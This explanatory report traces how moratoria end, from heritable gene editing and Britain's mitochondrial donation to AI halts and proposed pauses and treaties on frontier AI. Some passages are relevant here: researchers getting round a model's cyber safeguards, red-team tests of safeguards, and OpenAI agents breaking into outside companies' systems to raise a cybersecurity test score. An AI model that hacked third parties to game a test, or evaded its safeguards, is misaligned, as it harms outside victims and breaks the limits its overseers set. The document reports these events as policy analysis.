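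In November 2018, on the eve of a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had a simple way to prevent him from passing it on, so the editing met no real medical need. The edits did not match the natural variant he was trying to copy. He had also misled the parents about the project. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

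The summit's organisers condemned the experiment but said it was time to define a path towards proper clinical trials. They no longer listed consensus among their criteria, which included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and attention to the effects on society.

The scientists and ethicists who called for a moratorium in March 2019 restored the requirement for broad social agreement and came closer than anyone else to explaining it. They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, with no clinical use. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally, assessed the case openly and found broad consensus among its own people. They left national authorities to judge whether that consensus existed, but did not specify what the authorities should look for.

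Paul Berg signed the proposal 45 years after signing the letter that paused recombinant DNA research. David Baltimore, who had also signed that letter and chaired the 2015 summit, disagreed with the proposal because he thought fixed rules were a mistake when the science was changing so fast. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, preferred strict regulation to a moratorium, which she feared would last indefinitely and offer no route to responsible use.

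In 2020 an international commission set up by the American and British academies made the scientific condition much more exact. Clinics would have to show that they could reliably make the intended genetic change without making unwanted ones. The first uses should be for serious diseases with a single genetic cause, in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy child of their own by other means. For the public, the commission asked only that each country hold "extensive societal dialogue" before deciding, so a country could go ahead even if it heard mostly objections.

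The organisers of a third summit, in London in March 2023, said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". They cited a lack of safety standards and rules, and described public debate as important and continuing. In May 2025 three organisations representing the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year international moratorium. A fixed term postpones the question of how to recognise consensus. The organisations also had a practical interest, because their members develop treatments that make no heritable changes, and another scandal could frighten people away from those treatments. Later that year an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

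In ten years, nobody produced a test for consensus. Some ethicists who defend the phrase say this misses the point, because they understand consensus as a process in which people with different views keep talking until they find something they can live with. On that reading, the condition was useful because it denied scientists the right to decide alone. But a process with no recognisable end is a poor condition for lifting a moratorium, because opponents can always point to people who still disagree and supporters can always find a favourable poll. In a 2018 American survey, 72% of respondents approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but 65% said that testing the technique on human embryos, which researchers would have to do, would be taking it too far.

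### How Britain permitted mitochondrial donation

Mitochondrial donation, which researchers proposed in 1995, replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, and later generations can inherit the change. Faults in the 37 mitochondrial genes, which children get only from their mothers, can cause severe illness and early death. In the version used in Newcastle, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. They then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's fertilised egg. The child gets more than 99.8% of their DNA from the parents and the mitochondrial genes from the donor.

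British law forbids clinics to put an egg or embryo with altered DNA into a woman. When Parliament revised that law in 2008, it let ministers make an exception by regulations, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease and only if both Houses approved the regulations. Parliament set these terms before any clinic was ready to offer the treatment, and seven years before ministers used the power.

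The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), then convened a panel of experts, which reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time, the panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe and listed further experiments it wanted. Finding no evidence that they were unsafe was a lower standard than proving them safe, which nobody could do before the first children had grown up. An independent ethics body, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, concluded in 2012 that the treatment would be ethical if it proved acceptably safe and effective.

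The HFEA consulted the public in the second half of 2012. Like *GM Nation?*, the consultation combined an open questionnaire and public meetings with workshops for recruited members of the public. The HFEA also held a patients' focus group and ran its own survey of about a thousand people. The survey and workshops leaned in favour of the treatment, while the open questionnaire drew more opponents than supporters. The HFEA advised ministers that there was broad support for allowing the treatment under strict regulation.

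In 2014 the health department asked for comments on draft regulations. It received about 1,850 replies, roughly six in ten of them against. Ministers went ahead, partly because the consultation asked how to permit the treatment rather than whether to permit it.

On 3 February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, with members free to vote as they wished. That is 74.9%, just short of the three-quarters majority the whaling commission requires. Three weeks later the House of Lords rejected a proposal to have a committee examine the matter first, by 280 votes to 48, and then approved the regulations too.

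Even after legalisation, a clinic needed the HFEA's approval to begin. The HFEA waited for a fourth scientific review, which came in late 2016, and licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017. It also has to approve each patient. By July 2025 it had approved 35, and the Newcastle team reported that eight babies had been born to seven of them, all healthy at birth. Tests found little or none of the mothers' faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies.

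### What the critics said

Religious and secular critics thought the government had listened selectively. The two open consultations had drawn more opponents than supporters, yet the HFEA had reported broad support. The HFEA could give the same answer as New Zealand's royal commission, and more convincingly, because it had also surveyed a sample of the public. But the complaint that the 2014 exercise came too late to affect the main decision is fair.

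The government also damaged trust by adopting a working definition of genetic modification that excluded changes to mitochondrial DNA. Robert Winston, a fertility specialist and member of the Lords who supported the treatment, said that of course it was genetic modification. Ministers could have admitted this and still argued for the treatment, since the law named mitochondrial disease and did not depend on the definition.

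Critics argued that some of the panel's experiments were unfinished when Parliament voted, and that a donor's mitochondria might not work well with the parents' genes. They also worried that a few faulty mitochondria carried over from the mother's egg could multiply. A Greek trial of a similar technique for infertility gives this last concern some support, because one of six children had a large share of the mother's mitochondrial DNA. That mother had no mitochondrial disease, so the child was not in danger from it, but the same result might matter in Britain, where the mothers treated carry faulty mitochondria. Three of the eight Newcastle babies had low but detectable levels of their mother's mitochondrial DNA. Doctors will have to follow the children for many years, and they now tend to say the treatment reduces the risk of disease but doesn't remove it.

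Other critics pointed out that women could avoid the risk by using a donor's egg, though they would give up a genetic link to the child. Catholic bishops objected because the method destroys embryos. Some also feared that Britain had crossed an ethical line and would soon allow embryo editing, but more than ten years later it still hasn't.

### Why this prohibition could end

Supporters of the treatment had several advantages that supporters of embryo editing lacked. The exception was narrow, so a member of Parliament could vote for it while opposing other changes to human heredity. The people who would benefit were easy to identify, and some were parents who had lost several children. The HFEA had regulated fertility clinics since 1991, and many people trusted it. It could also refuse individual cases, so Parliament did not have to settle every scientific doubt before voting.

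The procedure mattered at least as much. A condition of "broad societal consensus" would have let both sides argue for years over the questionnaires. The 2008 law required a majority in each House, which everyone could check. The scientific reviews and the consultation informed that vote but did not replace it.

Mitochondrial donation passes the first consent test easily. It does well on the second, since patients, churches, scientists and the general public were all heard, though the future children could not be. Its record on the third is more mixed. MPs had four years of published reviews, but the Commons debated the regulations for only 90 minutes, and the argument over definitions left the public less informed than it should have been. MPs could have voted no, and a quarter of those voting did. There has been no serious attempt to reverse the decision, but eight small children are too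 few to show how people would react to a bad result.

Only He Jiankui and his colleagues have gone ahead with heritable gene editing, and their decision fails the first four tests. No authority had allowed it, the parents did not get an honest explanation, and the public heard about it only after the twins were born. On the fifth test, the response was a prison sentence and near-universal condemnation. The case that the public consented to the halt itself is stronger than the scientists' summits suggest, because elected legislatures in dozens of countries have passed laws forbidding heritable editing. In Britain, the 2008 power covers only mitochondrial disease, so Parliament would have to pass a new Act before a clinic could edit an embryo's nuclear genes and start a pregnancy.

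## How have halts on AI ended so far?

The two best-known halts on AI systems both ended within a month. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT in spring 2023 and let it return once OpenAI, its developer, had met a published list of conditions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, then dropped the restriction after eighteen days of private talks. Governments have also halted the building of data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on. Most proposals for a pause would stop companies from developing more capable AI, which none of these halts did.

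### Italy gives OpenAI a list

A data breach in March 2023 exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. On 30 March the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. According to the order, OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data, had no adequate legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. The order took effect at once and gave the company 20 days to respond (DataGuidance, 2023). OpenAI then closed the service to Italians itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023).

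The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante set out nine measures in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to carry out the first seven, and ChatGPT could return as soon as it had done so. In short, the company had to:

- explain how it used personal data for training, and show users a privacy notice before they signed up;
- let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and have false statements about them corrected or erased;
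- stop treating its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest";
- ask users in Italy their age and turn away those under 18.

The other two measures could come later, with a public information campaign due by 15 May and a plan for proper age verification due by 31 May.

Few of the moratoria described so far had an exit condition this clear. Anyone could check most of the items on the list, the Garante decided whether OpenAI had met them, and there was a deadline. But the list was fairly easy to satisfy. The age check relied on whatever age a user typed in, and the Garante told OpenAI to choose a new legal basis without first deciding whether either option was valid. OpenAI could comply within weeks because the Garante mainly wanted notices, forms and an age question, and did not require OpenAI to retrain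 the model.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had extended some of the changes to the rest of Europe, including a form that let users keep their chats out of training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) criticizes the regulators' overall record but credits the halt with forcing real changes to the product within weeks.

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned and fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land, the court ruled on a point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with data protection law. The complaint behind the halt was therefore still unresolved three years later, though Italians had been using ChatGPT for nearly all of that time.

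The outcomes of other European halts have depended heavily on the company's willingness to negotiate. Cross-Border Data Forum noted in March 2026 that Italy was still blocking DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, because its developer had not engaged with the privacy rules. Meta, by contrast, agreed with the Irish regulator in June 2024 to delay training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, then went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices and a better way to object. Meta's pause did apply to training, but only to one source of data.

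### Why Anthropic withdrew its models from everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive described the problem to the US treasury secretary on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

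Late the next afternoon the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that, "until further notice", it would need a licence before giving anyone abroad, or any foreign national, access to either model (News Times (2026)). US export rules can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to both models because, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

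Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic could take them offline because users reached them through servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Permission to release a model that stays on such servers is therefore easier to reverse than the comparison with GM seed suggests.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

Officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the bypass as minor and refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported a worry that China might copy the model. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't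 based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic's side describes a much more abrupt demand. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. The source also said that Anthropic had told officials about the release several times beforehand and nobody had objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company later reported that much weaker models had matched everything in Amazon's report.

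More than 100 cybersecurity and technology policy experts signed an open letter about the decision, and many in the field agreed that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Other observers thought Anthropic might have been reckless to release Fable at all (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's technical case is more detailed, but the company had a lot of money at stake, and officials have not published the evidence outsiders would need to check it.

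Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is responsible for assessing such risks. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that fairly describes their view, the bypass alone hardly explains the halt. Officials may have cared as much about how Anthropic responded to the bypass. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the halt would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem.

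### Eighteen days

Lutnick did not say in his first letter what would end the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that officials privately told Anthropic they would lift it once the company had addressed their security concerns. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, the officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI developer knows how to build. The talks had stalled by 16 June.

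Two days later four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask which criteria he would use to end the restriction, how long it would take and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted answers by 26 June.

On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but he kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed blocked until 30 June, when a third letter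 ended the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable returned worldwide the next day, and Mythos remained limited to approved partners.

Anthropic had added a filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The company made four commitments as well:

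- to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before release;
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and share the fixes;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Still, the change to the model was small, and the commitments were mostly about future releases. In Herzog and Parson's terms, a halt that began as risk management ended more like a bargain.

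### A licensing system without published criteria?

Ten days before the halt, Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, but critics say the government has created a licensing system anyway. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes the argument most fully. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best product overnight is unlikely to treat such a request as optional. Kessler came close to agreeing when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't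 follow the order's voluntary route.

Like the left-leaning Center for American Progress, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation calls the arrangement a de facto preapproval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The government rejects that description. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

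The lack of criteria is harder to defend than the power itself. Officials reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary programme in early August but were still keeping it secret in mid-October. Conner pointed out then, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. The legal basis for the export controls is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the controls ended before a court ruled.

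A government facing a real cyber threat can't wait for a new law, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a clear process set by law. Officials may also have good reason to keep details of a vulnerability secret. But they can act quickly and protect those details while still disclosing who decides and what standard a model must meet. The Garante also acted in an emergency, and it published its conditions twelve days later.

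### Data centres are a different question

A halt on building data centres limits AI only indirectly. A developer refused permission in one county can build in the next, or rent computers abroad, and continue training AI. Most local objections are about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution, and would also apply to data centres that aren't used for AI. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, which might slow AI down.

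Singapore replaced its halt on new data centres with a quota that it could raise as efficiency improved. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and by 2020 the existing ones used about 7% of the country's electricity. In 2022 it reopened applications through a small competition. Applicants had to show that a site would benefit the economy and use at most 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computers. More than twenty applied, and in 2023 the government chose four, with a combined capacity of about 80 megawatts. The country already had roughly 1,400 megawatts, and in 2024 the government announced plans for at least 300 more. Officials ran the whole process, with no public vote.

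On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures would restrict construction in various ways, and not all of them were moratoria. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). It is too early to know how any of the new restrictions will end.

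| | How long it lasted | Who ended it | What the authorities published | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Four weeks | Data protection authority | The order, nine measures and their deadlines | None in the decision, though anyone could read the conditions |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Eighteen days | Commerce secretary | No criteria for ending it | None |
| Singapore's data centres | About three years | Government | Criteria for new projects | No vote |
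| US local measures | Just beginning | Nobody yet | The text of each measure | Voters decided |

The two AI halts ended quickly for similar reasons. In each case a single company was losing business every day, knew whom to negotiate with, and could do enough in a few weeks to satisfy the officials. A halt on frontier development would involve many companies and much harder technical problems, so it would probably take much longer to end.

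Italy's halt does well on the consent test for authority, because a regulator applied an existing law, and fairly well on the one for information. The American halt does badly on nearly all the tests. Its legal authority was in doubt, and Lutnick negotiated its end with the company while the public learned about his letters mostly from the press. Users of ChatGPT and Fable had no formal say in either decision, and neither did non-users who might be harmed by a leak or a cyberattack.

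The data-centre votes do much better, partly because most of the noise and water use is local, so the voters are roughly the people affected.

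## What would end the AI pauses now proposed?

Italy's regulator and the US Commerce Department stopped companies from offering models that already existed. Campaigners, researchers and some AI companies now want to stop or slow the training of more capable ones. Some of their proposals end on a set date, which anyone can check but which doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Others require evidence of safety but don't make clear who would judge it. Only the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a condition.

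### From six months to two conditions

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

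The signers asked for a pause of "at least" six months, so the end date was less definite than it looked. They also thought that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident they could manage the risks, which was unlikely to happen in six months. No leading laboratory paused, so the question of how to end the pause never arose. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, announced a new AI company that July.

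Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right about the research. But the signers of the 2023 pause letter also wanted rules and auditors, and developers could have started on those without better models.

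In October 2025 the institute replaced the time limit with conditions. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text and the first signers, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The institute published a poll of Americans with the statement.

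Under this wording, the ban is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, but nobody would have to lift it once they did. The text also does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or whether the public has bought in. The ban's scope is uncertain too, because the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while other advocates of a halt mean all cognitive tasks. A developer could build AI that meets the first definition years before building AI that meets the second.

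The signers do not seem to agree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, it would work much like drug licensing, where a company that proves its product safe may sell it. His reading fits the scientific condition but not the public one, because regulators don't ask whether the public wants a new drug. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who also signed, thinks creating superintelligent machines is immoral and completely unnecessary. Russell and Moore can support the same ban today, but they would probably disagree about lifting it if scientists ever agreed that superintelligence was safe.

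### A treaty that limits training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how governments could put the Statement's prohibition into practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the amount of computation used to train AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

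- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, they could train freely.

The upper limit on training compute is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much. People could go on using existing models, but governments would have to find and monitor the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

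A fixed limit on computation becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 3⁵, or 243, times as much computation at the start. The halt would still be law, but it would have lost much of its effect. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms too. Inspectors can't detect that research by counting chips, so they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

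The halt could last for decades. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* quotes three of the draft's conditions for relaxing it: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence (making it do what people intend) work; strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology; and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

None of these three conditions mentions public support, although Scher and colleagues quote the Statement, including its call for public buy-in, and say they are fleshing out the prohibition it proposes. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Keeping the council small would make the limits easier to change, and these two countries matter most to enforcement. But two governments, one of them without competitive elections, could then raise the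 limits for everyone else.

### Companies ask to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that the industry was like a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz. That summer OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. OpenAI started and ended that pause itself.

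In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*). They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet, so they did not need to define what would end a pause.

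Amodei went further in his September essay, which proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law impedes agreement. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take "adequate time" to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators.

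The three steps don't define adequate time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The worry is fair, since a slowdown may help whoever is ahead. Evaluators who work inside the company but can publish what they find are still an improvement on Asilomar, where the scientists who wanted to resume the research also judged its danger.

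In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He proposes a law that would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the wait would be 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These halts have clear exits, but a wait ends on schedule whatever anyone finds, so its value depends on the testing and audits that Amodei also wants the law to require. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would let states regulate more strictly than the federal government. A state could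 then keep its own limits after Congress had relaxed the national ones, much as EU countries kept GM crops out of their fields.

Companies can also drop voluntary commitments to pause before a pause is needed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. This implied a sensible condition for ending the pause, which was that the safety measures had caught up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

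The Trump administration is not eager to make a pause compulsory either. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the administration regards slowing down as a threat in itself, and quotes a Treasury official: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The administration has been friendlier to outside evaluators, and encouraged companies to accept them in a voluntary accord in September.

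### A limit that moves

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

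So a pause would end in small steps, each with a safety condition. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if someone sets each limit, and the proof required to pass it, well in advance, but about right if companies can set both once they reach the limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested setting limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If the pieces that actually follow were assigned probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four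 equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor. In Pachocki's version, each company could adopt the common limits itself and promise not to go below one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity reflects improvements in how efficiently computation is used. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commentator who was unsure that perplexity is the right measure but thought it much better than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from such improvements.

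Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that the loss measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company that reached the limit could stop the first stage, spend more on the second, and get a more capable model with the same score. Similarly, England's fracking moratorium applies only above a certain volume of fluid, and drillers there now plan to inject less than that.

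Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers other figures on how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help outsiders follow the pace of development, but nobody has yet said what values should stop development or let it continue.

### What treaties say about ending

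Finke gives far more attention to how a pause would end than any of these proposals does. He looked at agreements on nuclear, naval and biological weapons, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none sets criteria for voiding the whole agreement. Some have a time limit, but the agreements mostly deal with what happens when one government wants to leave.

- New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ran for ten years. The two governments extended it by five years only days before it was due to expire in February 2021, but Russia later suspended its participation and the treaty has now expired.
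- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw over "extraordinary events" that threatened its supreme interests. The United States did so in 2002.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause. North Korea used it in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise its withdrawal.
- The Paris climate agreement lets a country leave with a year's notice, once three years have passed. The United States has given notice twice.

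These treaties are limited models for an AI pause. Nuclear weapons were never going to become safe, so negotiators had little reason to specify when the limits should end. The whaling moratorium, which Finke does not cover, is a closer match because its rules provided for a scientific review. The moratorium stayed in place after the scientists completed their work.

Finke then sets four criteria for a good condition, in order of priority. First, it should accurately track whether the danger has fallen, even when companies try to satisfy its wording and opponents try to prolong the halt. Second, it should preserve enough national sovereignty that governments can see a way out, or they may cheat or never join. Third, everyone should be able to verify when it is met. Fourth, it should have worked in earlier agreements. But he assumes that governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors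 feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and the current American government doesn't.

He grades seven kinds of condition by judgment, not measurement:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
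| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions settled later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The high mark for verifying an absence of incidents looks generous. Finke himself points out that it can be hard to tell whether a system, its user or its maker caused an incident, and that someone who wants the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

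Finke rates only one condition as highly accurate: preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope. A council of experts might estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, but governments could easily reject its estimate. The council might instead set technical tests. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a version to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had used the private test as its exit condition would have relaxed its limits before the public test exposed these weaknesses.

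### Writing the exit during the halt

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. Governments would set up an organisation at the start to draft the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the draft would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any country could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

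Postponing the conditions for ending a halt would let governments begin without first answering the hardest question, and by the fifth year they would know more about AI and about how the halt was working. It would also make somebody responsible for writing those conditions, which India's moratorium on Bt brinjal does not. New Zealand did something similar on a small scale when it wrote its GM rules during a two-year halt and finished on time, but it was a single government that had already decided to let the halt end.

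Finke models his AI treaty on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members first committed to research, and two years later they agreed on binding restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. His treaty would instead impose restrictions at once and leave the terms for loosening them until later. The ozone case shows that governments can tighten rules together as evidence of danger grows. It is weaker evidence that they could agree on when to loosen rules while companies expect enormous profits from an early end to them.

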